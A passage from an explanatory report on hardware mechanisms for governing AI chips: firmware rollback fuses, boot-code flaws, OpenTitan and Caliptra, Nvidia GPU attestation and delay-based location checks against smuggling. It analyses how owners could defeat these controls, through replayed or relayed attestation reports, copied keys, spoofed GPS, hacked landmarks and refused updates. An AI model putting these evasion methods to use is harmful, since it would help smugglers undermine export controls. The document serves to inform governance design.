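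A routine update doesn't use up a fuse unless the manufacturer raises the security version number to block earlier releases. A governance scheme might block earlier releases more often. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a chip's governance processor might have to install an update regularly, perhaps every three months, or stop the chip from operating. If every update blocked the one before, 128 fuses would last 32 years. CHIPS Alliance requires room for at least 64 steps, which would last 16 years and should still outlast an accelerator's useful life. If the fuses did run out, the manufacturer could still issue patches but could no longer block the releases they replaced.

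Caliptra has room for only four of the manufacturer's conventional signing keys. Each has its own fuse, and burning it revokes the key and blocks every release signed with it. The manufacturer can revoke at most three keys, because the chip must still accept one.

Operators have reason to dislike rollback protection, because once the counter has risen they can't return to the old release if the new one is faulty. Caliptra therefore has a fuse that turns the protection off, for companies that manage firmware versions another way. A regulator would have to keep that fuse out of the owner's control or check its state, which the boot code includes in its measurements.

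The counter also has no effect until the chip installs the new release. An owner who wants to keep using the hole in release 5 can refuse the update, perhaps by keeping the chip offline. The update deadline that Petrie and colleagues suggest is meant to prevent this, but firmware enforces the deadline, so the same hole might let the owner disable it.

### Flaws in boot code, weak checks and stolen keys

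Boot code in ROM can't be changed after the chip is made, which protects it from tampering but also prevents repairs. In 2018 the security researcher Kate Temkin disclosed a flaw in the boot code of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in Nintendo's Switch console, that allowed owners to run software Nintendo had not approved. An update could not fix the flaw, so Nintendo could correct it only in consoles it had not yet made.

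A similar flaw in an accelerator could make it possible to bypass any rule in the firmware of a whole generation of chips. The remedies would be to replace the chips or to stop trusting their reports. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to look for flaws before production. NCC Group (2023), a security consultancy, spent 30 person-days testing Caliptra's boot code and firmware. The Caliptra team fixed all the reported flaws, then corrected another that the consultants found while testing the fixes.

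The signature check can also be weak. In 2025 Google researchers disclosed that several generations of AMD processors used an unsuitable hash function to check microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions, so someone with administrator control of a machine could load microcode that AMD had never approved. AMD issued updates that strengthened the check, and cloud customers could use attestation to confirm that a server had the fix.

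Even a well-designed signature check fails if someone steals the signing key. In 2022 intruders broke into Nvidia and leaked two of its certificates for signing Windows drivers and their private keys. Criminals then used the stolen keys to sign malware. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them, so administrators had to block the certificates explicitly. These keys were for drivers, which run on the host computer, not for GPU firmware.

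A stolen firmware key could do more damage to a governance scheme, because firmware signed by the thief would run on every chip that accepted the key. The manufacturer would have to revoke the key in each chip's fuses and sign new releases with another. In the meantime, measured boot would offer some protection if verifiers checked firmware hashes against a list of approved releases instead of accepting any firmware with a valid signature. They would then reject the thief's firmware because its hash would not be on the list.

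These remedies work best when the owner wants them. A cloud company that fears intruders has good reason to install AMD's fix, but an owner trying to escape a rule has no reason to, and already has the administrator control that the AMD flaw required. That owner could also refuse an update that revokes a stolen key. A regulator would need some way to put pressure on the owner, such as rejecting attestations from unpatched chips or withholding an operating licence. An owner with physical access could also try to make the chip accept a bad signature by disturbing its power supply during the signature check.

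### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Because OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs, outsiders can look for such flaws in them. Anyone can also use the designs in a product.

The first OpenTitan product is a small chip that sits beside a larger processor and has its own processor, memory and cryptographic circuits. According to OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, the boot code reads a description attached to the next stage of firmware, finds the matching key among those stored on the chip and uses it to check the firmware's signature. The chip also supports a quantum-resistant signature scheme.

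Nuvoton makes this chip, which was shipping in Chromebook laptops by March 2026, according to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026). Google expected to begin using it in data centres later that year. Another version, Darjeeling, is meant to go inside larger chips. OpenTitan lists an October 2025 announcement by the chip company Rivos that it had provisioned a security block based on Darjeeling, which is a development milestone rather than a production deployment.

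The full Caliptra design has about 1.64 million logic gates, about 62% of them for cryptographic circuits and for storing and moving keys (Bryankel, 2025, *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft post). CHIPS Alliance puts Caliptra's area at about a quarter of a square millimetre, less than a thousandth of the area of a large data-centre GPU, so space on the chip is unlikely to be a serious obstacle.

The public evidence that Caliptra is in production chips is weaker. CHIPS Alliance describes its use in AMD's server chips, and in the chips that Google and Microsoft design for their own clouds, as a commitment. Bryankel claims "broad adoption" but names no chip on sale. Axiado, which makes control chips for servers, advertises a design that includes Caliptra, but this does not show that it sells the chip in volume. None of this evidence shows that a leading AI accelerator uses either design.

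Open inspection makes mistakes easier to find. Outside firms have used formal verification, a mathematical method of proving that a design has certain properties, on Caliptra. Researchers have also attacked finished OpenTitan chips. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, describes exposing the silicon, using lasers to cause errors and looking for secrets in the signals the chip gives off. The institute worked with Google and lowRISC, the non-profit that maintains OpenTitan, and the tests led to improvements for later chips. Other laboratories can repeat the tests with the published tools. But the institute's summary does not estimate how much effort a successful attack would take, which a regulator would want to know.

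An open design also doesn't prove that a particular chip follows it. A factory could alter the boot code, and an auditor might have to take sample chips apart to find out. Firmware is easier to check. Caliptra's firmware file identifies the version of the source code used to build it, so an auditor could build that version and compare its hash with the one the chip measured. This works only if the build process produces an identical file each time.

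The rest of the accelerator may still be secret. CHIPS Alliance leaves physical protection and integration with the larger chip to the chipmaker, whose own firmware may be closed. If that closed firmware contains a usage rule, Caliptra can help show which version ran, but an auditor can't read the code to see how the rule works.

### Who may replace the firmware

Firmware that the owner can't replace has uses besides regulation. It stops an intruder with administrator control from installing malicious firmware that would survive a fresh installation of the operating system. It can also protect cloud customers from a provider that wants to spy on their work. It matters most for usage restrictions, because there the owner is the one most likely to want the firmware changed.

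The argument against letting only the manufacturer sign firmware is that the owner must rely on it for every firmware repair. If the manufacturer goes out of business or stops supporting an old chip, the owner can't fix a known security flaw, even with the necessary skills. The owner also can't remove a function it distrusts. The manufacturer, or a government able to give it orders, could use updates to change how the chip works after the sale. The same signing key may cover many chips, so one bad decision or the theft of the key could affect them all.

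Caliptra gives the owner a veto over firmware changes. Its firmware needs signatures from both the manufacturer and the owner, and the owner can burn the hash of its own key into the fuses. Neither party can then change the firmware without the other's agreement, so the owner can't remove a rule alone but can refuse a security patch or a stricter rule. Compulsory updates would weaken this veto, since an owner who refused to sign would lose the use of the chip.

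Google says that OpenTitan's method of transferring ownership reduces the need for joint signatures and puts the owner "in full control" of the update schedule. This suits a company that wants to be independent of its supplier, but a regulator could not rely on a restriction in firmware that the owner controls.

If a rule requires only honest reporting, owners may not need to give up the freedom to choose their chips' firmware. Some Android phones let their owners unlock them and install another operating system, after which attestation reports that the phone is unlocked. Accelerators could work similarly, and a regulator could treat unlocked chips as unverified. This arrangement could not enforce a limit on use, because the owner could unlock the chip and run it at full speed.

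Another compromise is to lock only the part that enforces the rule. Petrie and colleagues propose a separate governance processor with an open design, so that outsiders can inspect the code the owner can't change. Petrie and Aarne would allow updates to that code only if enough named parties approve. If five parties held keys and any three could approve an update, a thief with two keys could not change the rule, and two parties could not block a patch. The owner could be one of the five. But Petrie and Aarne would also let an update change the conditions for approving later ones, so without a further safeguard, three parties could vote to exclude the other two.

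## Remote attestation: proving a chip's identity and firmware at a distance

Measured boot leaves a record of a chip's firmware inside the chip. With remote attestation, the chip signs that record and sends it to someone who can't inspect the machine. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, published a common vocabulary for this process in *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The document calls the reporting device the attester and its report the evidence. A verifier checks the evidence and passes its conclusion to a relying party, which decides what to do.

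### The exchange and its roles

The document leaves the details to individual products, but a typical exchange has five steps:

1. The verifier picks a new random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip signs the nonce together with its firmware measurements and returns the signed report with its certificates.
3. The verifier follows the certificates up to a manufacturer's key that it already trusts, and checks that the manufacturer has not revoked any of them.
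4. It checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurements with the values it expects.
5. It gives a signed result to the relying party, which acts on it.

The verifier depends on two other roles. An endorser vouches for the chip's key, usually with a certificate, and a reference value provider supplies the expected measurements. One organisation can fill several roles.

| Role | With an Nvidia GPU in a cloud | Under a possible export rule |
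|---|---|---|
| Attester | The GPU | The exported GPU |
| Endorser | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Reference value provider | Nvidia | Nvidia, or an auditor with access to the firmware |
| Verifier | Nvidia's online service, or software the customer runs | Nvidia, or a laboratory working for the regulator |
| Relying party | A customer deciding whether to send data | An official deciding whether to allow the next sale |

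Unless the regulator finds someone else for the middle three roles, it relies on the company whose exports it is regulating.

The fifth step requires leverage over the chip's owner, and the Trusted Computing Group calls for a privilege that depends on the attestation result. A cloud customer can withhold its data, but a regulator has to withhold something else the owner wants, such as the next shipment of chips.

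Birkholz and colleagues have the relying party treat a device as non-compliant until it receives a good attestation result. Under that default, an owner gains nothing by refusing to answer. A regulator that adopted this default would need a grace period for network faults.

The result can reach the relying party in two ways. In the passport model, the chip sends its evidence to the verifier and receives a signed result, which it can show to any number of relying parties. In the background-check model, the chip gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, who work at Intel and Nvidia, write that Intel's attestation service supports both models.

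A data centre with many customers might prefer a passport, since one check can serve them all. But the passport describes the chip only at the time of the check, so it should expire quickly in case the firmware changes. The background check gives a more recent answer but exposes the raw evidence to the relying party. That evidence can reveal the exact firmware version, which would help an attacker who knows of a flaw in it.

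### What the random number prevents

The toy signature scheme from earlier shows what happens if the verifier leaves out the nonce. Suppose a chip has the public key (33, 3) and the private key 7, and its approved firmware has the hash 5. If the chip signs only the hash, its signature is always 14. The owner can record that signature, install altered firmware with the hash 6, and answer every later request with 14. The verifier will accept it each time because it is a valid signature on the approved hash.

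Now let the chip add the nonce to the hash before signing. If Monday's nonce is 20, the chip signs 25:

25⁷ = 6,103,515,625, which leaves 31 after division by 33.

The verifier reverses the step with the public key:

31³ = 29,791, which leaves 25.

That matches 20 + 5, so the report passes. On Tuesday the nonce is 11, so the verifier expects 16. Monday's signature still gives 25, so the recording fails.

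The nonce also has to be unpredictable. If the verifier used consecutive numbers, the owner could start the chip with approved firmware, collect signatures for the next thousand numbers, and then load any other firmware and answer challenges with the saved signatures.

A fresh signature can cover an old measurement. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a chip may measure its firmware at startup and store the value until someone asks for it. An attacker who takes over the running firmware might leave the stored hash unchanged. The chip's state can also change just after it signs. More frequent checks shorten the time between such a change and the next check, but they don't help with an old measurement unless the chip measures its firmware again.

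A nonce requires a live exchange with each chip, but there are alternatives. A chip with a trustworthy clock could sign the time, though many trusted execution environments have no clock of their own. Another method is to periodically broadcast a new identifier to all the chips and verifiers, and have each chip include the latest one in its report. The verifier then doesn't have to track a separate number for every chip, which could be useful for a large fleet. However, anyone who can delay the broadcast to the verifier may get old evidence accepted as new.

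### Nvidia's version on the H100

Nvidia introduced attestation for confidential computing with its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100, but has published only an outline of the design. Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed much of the rest by reading patents and the open parts of the driver and by intercepting messages between the driver and an H100. Their paper, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), is the most detailed public description, though some of it is inferred because they could not look inside the hardware.

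Nvidia burns a unique device identity key into each GPU's fuses. At startup, the GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to produce an attestation key, much as in the DICE scheme. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which signs the attestation reports.

A chain of five certificates links the attestation key to Nvidia. The GPU supplies the first two, for the attestation key and the identity key. The driver on the host supplies the other three, including Nvidia's root certificate at the top. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier replaces the supplied root with its own copy. It then uses an Nvidia service to check whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

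The GPU's report identifies the firmware and driver versions and contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component or setting. The verifier uses the versions to download two matching reference integrity manifests, which are signed files that list the expected values. One covers the driver release and the other covers the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the graphics card. According to Nvidia, the measurements cover the hardware configuration, the firmware, the state of the GPU during startup and operation, and the low-level code that the driver loads onto it. If all the measurements match the expected values, the user can switch the GPU into its ready state for confidential work.

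Customers can run these checks themselves or send the evidence to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service. Nvidia runs this service in a protected cloud environment that itself supports attestation, and the service returns a signed token with the results. Nvidia's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* ranks the company's own service above the alternatives. That may be right for a customer worried about a dishonest cloud provider, because the check takes place outside the provider's machines, but it is less reassuring to anyone who wants a check on Nvidia.

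The H100 can sign a report by itself, but it needs the host's central processor (CPU) to help protect a workload. Data reach the GPU from a program on the host, where the machine's operator could read them. Nvidia therefore relies on a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the rest of the host can't read it. The driver runs inside this virtual machine and agrees on secret keys with the GPU, and the two then encrypt what they send each other. Intel (2026), whose processors provide one form of this memory encryption, describes attestation of the GPU alone as incomplete for confidential computing.

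A regulator may not need the complete arrangement. The GPU's own signature, which a dishonest host can't forge, can show that a certain GPU exists and which firmware it is running. The CPU matters if the regulator also wants to know about the host's software or the GPU's workload.

### Blackwell, Vera Rubin and the GPU in a group

Gu and colleagues tested one H100 at a time because their server did not support confidential computing across several GPUs. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, extends the protection to NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems that encrypt data sent over NVLink and between the CPU and the GPU. This matters for large models, which are too big for one GPU and must pass data between several.

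The startup sequence changed too. On Hopper, one security processor inside the GPU checks and starts the GPU's control processor. From Blackwell onwards, a different security processor can do this, judging by the driver code that Gu and colleagues examined. They interpret the change as consolidating security functions in one place. It makes no obvious difference to a verifier, which already has to trust the part of the GPU that contains both processors.

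Intel's service now accepts evidence from up to eight GPUs in a single request and returns a token with an overall result and a set of results for each GPU. Intel and its customers have validated this on the H100 and the B200, a Blackwell GPU.

Less is public about Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Nvidia says its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, can attest Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but not Hopper ones, although Hopper GPUs support attestation by other means. Nvidia's announcement doesn't explain why Hopper is excluded or how the attestation exchange works on Vera Rubin. A rule that relied on this service would leave out H100s, the Hopper GPUs that make up much of the installed stock.

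### Who decides what the right values are

The comparison in the fourth step is reliable only if the expected values are correct. Nvidia generates the manifests as it builds each driver and firmware release, then signs them and hosts them on its own servers. Anyone can look them up, and an IETF wiki page shows that the collection covers switches and network cards as well as GPUs.

But public hashes don't reveal what the firmware does. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user asked whether the driver values could be reproduced without querying a GPU. The reply described what the GPU measures but gave no method for reproducing the values. Outsiders can rebuild Caliptra's firmware from its source code and compare the hashes, but much of Nvidia's firmware is closed source. A match shows that the GPU is running what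 Nvidia released, but the verifier has to trust Nvidia about what that firmware does.

Everyone therefore has to trust Nvidia's build system and database. If an intruder slipped malicious code into a release before Nvidia built it, Nvidia could sign a manifest for that code, and every GPU running it would pass attestation. A government that could compel Nvidia to make a secret change could do the same. The Trusted Computing Group makes a similar point about cloud providers, saying that an unexplained hash offers no protection if a state can force a provider to install compromised software. The hash becomes meaningful when somebody has audited the software it identifies.

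A GPU running outdated firmware with a known vulnerability can still pass attestation, because the verifier checks it against the manifest for whichever version the GPU reports. Nvidia could prevent this by revoking the certificate behind that manifest. Alternatively, the relying party could require a minimum version as well as a passing result, since Nvidia's token states the driver and firmware versions.

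The opposite error is also possible. In Intel's sample token, the GPU's own certificate lasts until the end of the year 9999, but the certificates for the expected values expire in October and December 2027. If Nvidia didn't renew them, a GPU that nobody had touched could start to fail attestation. A regulator would have to distinguish such a failure from tampering before it punished anyone.

Customers who use a second company's verifier, such as Intel's, still depend on Nvidia. Intel's service checks the CPU's evidence but sends the GPU's evidence to Nvidia. If Nvidia's service is slow or unavailable, Intel issues no token, and the nonce may expire before the customer can try again. Intel also offers a local verifier that avoids this call, but it still needs manifests and revocation status from Nvidia. To verify GPUs independently, a regulator would have to obtain the firmware's source code,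 audit it, build it and compile its own list of acceptable hashes. The regulator would need Nvidia's cooperation and would have to repeat the work for each new release.

The vendor also sets the terms of access. Nvidia offers a research and development version of its attestation services on the condition that customers don't use it in production. A government that based a rule on the production version would presumably need Nvidia to agree to keep it available, including to buyers it no longer does business with.

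### Tying the report to one machine

A valid report shows that some genuine GPU was running the expected firmware, but not that this GPU is the one doing the work. Birkholz and colleagues require a secure link between the evidence and the machine it describes, because an attacker could otherwise present a report from a healthier machine.

A hospital might rent a protected server to analyse patient records. If the cloud provider has an intact server, A, and a tampered one, B, then B can pass the hospital's nonce to A and return A's report. The nonce is fresh and the signature is valid, so the hospital concludes that B is safe. Asking for a CPU report as well doesn't help, because B can get that from A too.

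The usual defence is to encrypt the data so that only the attested machine can read them. The confidential virtual machine on A creates a new key pair and has the CPU include a hash of the public key in its signed report. The hospital uses that key to set up an encrypted connection. B can still relay messages, but it can't read the patient records.

The verifier needs to confirm that the GPU it is checking is connected to the same virtual machine. In Nvidia's design, the driver inside the virtual machine sets up the encrypted session with the GPU and collects its report. A compromised driver could hold a session with one GPU and hand over a report from another, so the verifier has to know that the driver can be trusted.

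The GPU's report can't establish that the driver is unmodified. A user on Nvidia's forum had loaded a modified driver for another purpose and was surprised that attestation still succeeded. According to a reply, the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but Nvidia's attestation does not check the driver itself. The CPU's attestation has to cover the driver, along with the other software in the virtual machine.

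The complete argument therefore has three links. The CPU's report attests to the software in the virtual machine, including the driver. The driver confirms that its session leads to a particular GPU. That GPU's report attests to its own firmware. Intel calls the combined check composite attestation and recommends it over checking the GPU alone. But if an attacker breaks into the virtual machine, the rest of the argument fails. Gu and colleagues cite many published flaws in the protections that Intel and AMD processors provide, some of which can be exploited only with physical access.

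The encrypted session also has weaknesses. Gu and colleagues intercepted commands from the driver to an H100 and found that the contents were encrypted but much of the accompanying information was not. A malicious host might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands without reading them. The researchers also scanned about 4.2 million register positions that a host might use to inspect the GPU. With confidential mode on, 1,042 still returned data, and Nvidia has not documented what they all contain. None of this allowed the researchers to forge a report, and they told Nvidia what they had found. But a good report at the start of a session does not guarantee that everything after it is secure.

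These links suit a cloud customer better than a regulator. The customer chooses the software in the virtual machine and so knows which hash to expect. The regulator would be checking a virtual machine built by the owner or a tenant, and would have to require an approved driver, or perhaps even an approved copy of the whole system. The customer also has secret data, which makes the encryption useful. An inspector at a warehouse sends no secrets, so encryption doesn't stop a smuggler from relaying the nonce to a chip abroad.

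### Accelerators that check each other

When several accelerators work on one model, something must determine which chips can safely exchange data. If the host decides, a compromised host could add an impostor to the group. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues would require accelerators with direct access to the most sensitive models to authenticate each other before exchanging data, "without host-mediated trust". The accelerators would also have to prove their identity and firmware to remote parties in a way that anyone could check without trusting the host.

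An Nvidia GPU's signature doesn't depend on the host, and Blackwell encrypts the traffic between GPUs. But Thiergart and colleagues report that Blackwell still relies on the CPU's trusted execution environment to verify code and isolate the GPU's memory. They want the accelerator to be able to block the host from accessing its memory, whatever software the host is running.

Unlike Nvidia's Blackwell, Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, removes the CPU from the set of components a user has to trust. The accelerator controls access to its own memory, and its firmware attests to the sequence of tasks it receives, which is closer to a report on the workload than anything in Nvidia's attestation. Ascend-CC shows that researchers can design an accelerator this way, but it is not evidence about the chips Huawei sells.

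The standard is for companies protecting their own models, which can be assumed to want the checks to work. A regulator can't assume this of a chip's owner, and would have even more reason to leave out the host. Thiergart and colleagues expect such hardware features to take years to develop and advise buyers to approach chipmakers before the designs are settled.

### What a valid report leaves out

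Nvidia says that attestation confirms that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". A successful check is evidence for the first two claims if the keys and expected values are sound. The third goes further than the evidence, because authentic, unmodified firmware can still have a serious bug that lets an attacker in. The safer conclusion is that a device with a particular key recently signed a report that it had started with particular firmware.

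Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists what the company's tokens contain. The latest version has 31 entries for each GPU. They include the status of the certificates, whether the nonce and the measurements matched, the driver and firmware versions, the GPU's model and unique identifier, and whether secure boot and debug access are on. No entry gives the workload, the user or the location.

A GPU training a frontier model could therefore produce the same report as one forecasting the weather. Confidential computing makes the difference harder to see, because it is designed to hide the work from the machine's operator. To learn what ran, a regulator would need further mechanisms, such as an on-chip meter that counts operations, which Ansari lists among those still needing research and development. The GPU's key identifies the chip, but only the cloud provider's records can link that chip to the person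 renting it.

An attestation report also doesn't show what other chips the operator has. A company with 10,000 GPUs could have 8,000 of them answer every request and keep 2,000 disconnected, and all 8,000 reports would be true. Nvidia's attestation token has an optional entry for the links between a GPU and the switches that connect it to other GPUs. This might help a verifier work out which chips share a system, but it wouldn't reveal a separate cluster in another building. An investigator would have to start from sales records to find the other 2,000 GPUs.

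A genuine chip may also be in the wrong hands. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that uses attestation to admit only its own laptops to its network, rather than every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer. A smuggled GPU has a real Nvidia key and can run Nvidia's current firmware, so it could pass every technical check. Catching it would require an ownership registry, which Nvidia's attestation doesn't provide. Nvidia can, however, flag individual chips by putting a certificate on hold, which adds a warning to the attestation token. It could do this for chips reported missing.

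The exchange can leave clues to a GPU's location outside the token. Nvidia's privacy notice says its service collects IP addresses and the unique identities of the GPUs it checks, and deletes them when it no longer needs them. These records might give an investigator a lead if, for example, a GPU sold to a company in Malaysia had contacted the service from an address in China. But an owner who expected this could send the traffic through a computer in Malaysia, and the service would record that computer's address instead.

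## Verifying where a chip is

A delay-based location check uses a signal's travel time to calculate how far away a chip could be. Travel time is harder to fake than an IP address because no signal moves faster than light. Brass and Aarne proposed such checks for AI accelerators in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

### Distance from a round trip

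A landmark, a server at a known place, sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with its device key, as in attestation, and the landmark records how long the signed reply takes to return.

Suppose it took 4 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, and the signal had to go there and back:

maximum distance = 4 × 300 ÷ 2 = 600 km

Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 200 km per millisecond. If the signal in a 4-millisecond round trip went entirely through fibre, the chip is within 400 km of the landmark. It is probably nearer, because cables take detours, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign. The landmark can't separate signing time from travel time. Each millisecond of signing adds 150 km to the distance limit calculated from light's speed in a vacuum, so the reply has to be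 quick to compute.

One measurement places the chip within a circle around the landmark, and measurements from several landmarks narrow the area. For example, a chip might be halfway between two landmarks 1,000 km apart on a straight road. If signals travel at fibre speed and each round trip takes 6 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km of both landmarks, so it must be between the 400 km and 600 km marks.

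### Delays, relays and copied keys

The owner can delay the replies. In this example, adding 3 milliseconds to each reply would raise both limits to 900 km, so the chip could be anywhere between the 100 km and 900 km marks. That range is less informative but still contains the chip. Delay can make a chip seem farther away but not nearer, because to seem nearer the chip would have to guess the random number and send its signature before the number arrived.

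A fast reply can prove that a chip is near a permitted place, but a slow reply doesn't rule out a forbidden location, because a chip in Shanghai can easily take as long to reply as one in Brazil. A regulator would therefore have to make the buyer show that the chip is close to an approved landmark and treat slower replies as inconclusive.

A warehouse inspector can also use timing to detect a relay to a chip elsewhere. If that chip is 3,000 km away, its signature can't come back in less than 20 milliseconds, whereas a chip in the room could reply much sooner if it signed fast enough.

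All of this depends on the key staying in the chip. If someone copies the key to a laptop in Singapore, the laptop can answer a landmark there while the chip works in China, and the landmark will measure the distance to the laptop instead of the chip. The same would happen if the key sat in a separate component that the owner could unplug and leave behind. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, who says that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the secret key is on the same piece of silicon as the processor. Removing it would take highly specialised tools, though according to the article this may not deter a determined attacker.

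The verifier also has to choose which signal speed to assume. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, but if the verifier assumes that speed, it will be unable to confirm the location of many chips whose owners reported it truthfully. After some experiments with real network delays, IAPS suggested that this could happen in more than half of cases. Assuming the speed of light in fibre gives fewer inconclusive results, but a radio or laser link could in principle be faster. Brass and Aarne doubt that this would be practical, since converting the signal at each end takes time.

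Many geolocation methods go further and estimate a position by allowing for the usual delays in internet traffic. These estimates are more precise but easier to manipulate. An owner could make a chip seem nearer than it is by leasing "dark fibre", an unused strand of cable, to avoid the usual detours and congestion. IAPS puts the rent at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, or $7,800 to $117,000 a month for a line from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdansk in Poland. Anyone smuggling hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers could easily afford that.

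Delaying the replies to some landmarks more than others can also move an estimated position. The study cites experiments by Gill and colleagues (2010) in which attackers shifted the position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. A strict limit based on the speed of light resists both tricks, because the circle it defines still contains the chip however the owner delays or speeds up the traffic.

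Timing a chip's response to a landmark server can't reliably limit how far away the chip is if the server has been hacked, because the server can report a shorter time than it measured. Brass and Aarne cite a study in which attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks moved the estimated position by about 700 km. They warn that landmarks inside China would be especially exposed, because Chinese agents could reach the machines.

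### How many landmarks, and how precise

Checking that a chip is outside a restricted country is easier than finding a chip that could be anywhere. IAPS illustrates this with a landmark in Osaka and real network delays. A chip in Tokyo has a one-way delay of 4.665 milliseconds, which at fibre speed puts it within 933 km of the landmark and makes a location in China implausible. A chip in Shanghai has a one-way delay of 24.24 milliseconds, which puts it within 4,848 km. That area includes Japan and much of China, so an investigator would have to do further checks.

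The Tokyo result depends on the assumed signal speed. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the distance limit would be about 1,400 km, which is enough to include Shanghai, so the same compliant chip would fail the check. A second landmark in Tokyo would solve this by shortening the delay.

The farther a landmark is from the territory to be ruled out, the more delay the check can tolerate. A 12-millisecond round trip to Singapore puts a chip within 1,800 km of it, even if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. That rules out Hainan, China's southernmost province, which is more than 1,900 km away. Near a border, the round trip must be much shorter. Gdansk is only about 100 km from Kaliningrad, so a landmark in Gdansk would need a round trip of less than 1 millisecond at fibre speed to rule out Kaliningrad.

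A poor connection can make the method fail regardless of distance. In the data that Brass and Aarne used, a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. At the speed of light in fibre, that delay shows only that the two ends are within 35,600 km of each other, which is true of any two places on Earth. All the chips in a data centre share its connection, so such failures would probably affect whole sites rather than scattered chips. An investigator could resolve many of them by finding a better route or a closer landmark.

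IAPS expects the anti-smuggling version to need several dozen landmarks at most, mostly in East Asia, Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe. It estimates that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Its tentative figures for each server are an initial $1,500 to $3,000, plus $2,000 to $6,500 a year. For 36 servers over three years, that comes to $270,000 to $810,000. These figures exclude the cost of following up suspicious results, which could easily be more than the cost of the servers.

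AI Frontiers cites research estimating that fewer than 500 landmarks would provide worldwide coverage with good accuracy, and suggests that the system's operator could rent servers from cloud providers.

Published accuracy figures vary because they describe different things. IAPS gives a range of roughly 10 to 1,000 km for delay-based methods and cites a 2023 algorithm with a median error below 10 km when landmarks are plentiful and well placed. This median applies when nobody is trying to deceive the verifier, and half the errors are larger. Enforcing an export rule requires an error bound that holds even when the owner cheats, which will usually be much larger than the median.

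### GPS, network addresses and inspections

An alternative is a satellite receiver, which can find its position to within a few metres, but satellite signals may not reach a chip inside a metal rack in a large data centre. Encrypted GPS is for military use, and civilian signals are unencrypted, so a chip's owner can broadcast false ones. IAPS cites a demonstration of such an attack that cost about $200, and another in which researchers at the University of Texas steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong. Some receivers resist false signals, but they typically need extra hardware, such as several antennas.

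Nearby mobile phone masts and Wi-Fi networks can also indicate where a chip is, but the accelerator would need an antenna to detect them. Using network addresses requires no new hardware. The table compares these methods and includes accuracy figures from IAPS where it gives them.

| Method | Accuracy | How an owner could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | About 3 to 100 m outdoors | Broadcast false signals |
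| Phone masts and Wi-Fi | About 50 to 500 m in most cities | Imitate the transmitters |
| IP address | Often the right country, less reliably the right city | Send traffic through a proxy |
| Delay to landmarks | About 10 to 1,000 km | Copy the chip's key or take over a landmark |
| Inspection | The exact building | Show replicas, or move the chips after the visit |

Inspection is the only method that gives an exact address without relying on a signal the owner can intercept. But it is slow and expensive, and the server prosecution suggests that replicas can fool an inspector who reads labels. Remote checks and visits work better together. Daily delay measurements could show which sites have a problem, and an inspector at one of them could have each chip sign a random number over a short cable.

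### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The closest thing to a location check in commercial use is Fleet Intelligence, a service Nvidia designed for data-centre maintenance. Nvidia previewed it in December 2025 as an optional way for operators to find overheating, failing parts and wasted capacity. The company said that the software could only read data and that its GPUs had no hardware tracking, kill switches or back doors. Nvidia made the service generally available for free in May 2026.

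The customer installs a program, called an agent, on each host. The agent regularly collects telemetry, such as the GPU's temperature, power use, workload level and errors, and sends it to Nvidia's cloud. The operator can then see every enrolled machine on a dashboard. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it collects.

On supported GPUs, the agent also requests an attestation report and sends it to Nvidia's verification service, either daily or on demand. According to Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, the instructions for one version of the agent, this function works only on Blackwell and newer GPUs that are not running in confidential-computing mode. For Hopper GPUs, the service relies on the host's unverified report of which GPU it is monitoring. The same instructions include a one-line command that removes the agent.

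How the service determines location is less clear. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes how customers can group machines in similar places into "compute zones", which might be data centres, states or countries. A new machine starts as unassigned and the customer chooses its zone, so a dishonest customer could put a machine in China into a zone called Malaysia. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes list a location field for each machine and each compute zone, but that entry doesn't explain where the values come from.

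Press reports also describe an independent measurement. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, which relays a Reuters report, explains that the software estimates a chip's position from the delay between the GPU and Nvidia's servers. This is reportedly about as accurate as looking up an IP address. The security of the check depends on whether the clock stops on a reply signed by the GPU itself, which these accounts don't specify. If the software only times the host's replies, a host in Malaysia could answer promptly and later forward a genuine attestation report from a GPU in China. The short delay would then reflect the host's location rather than the GPU's.

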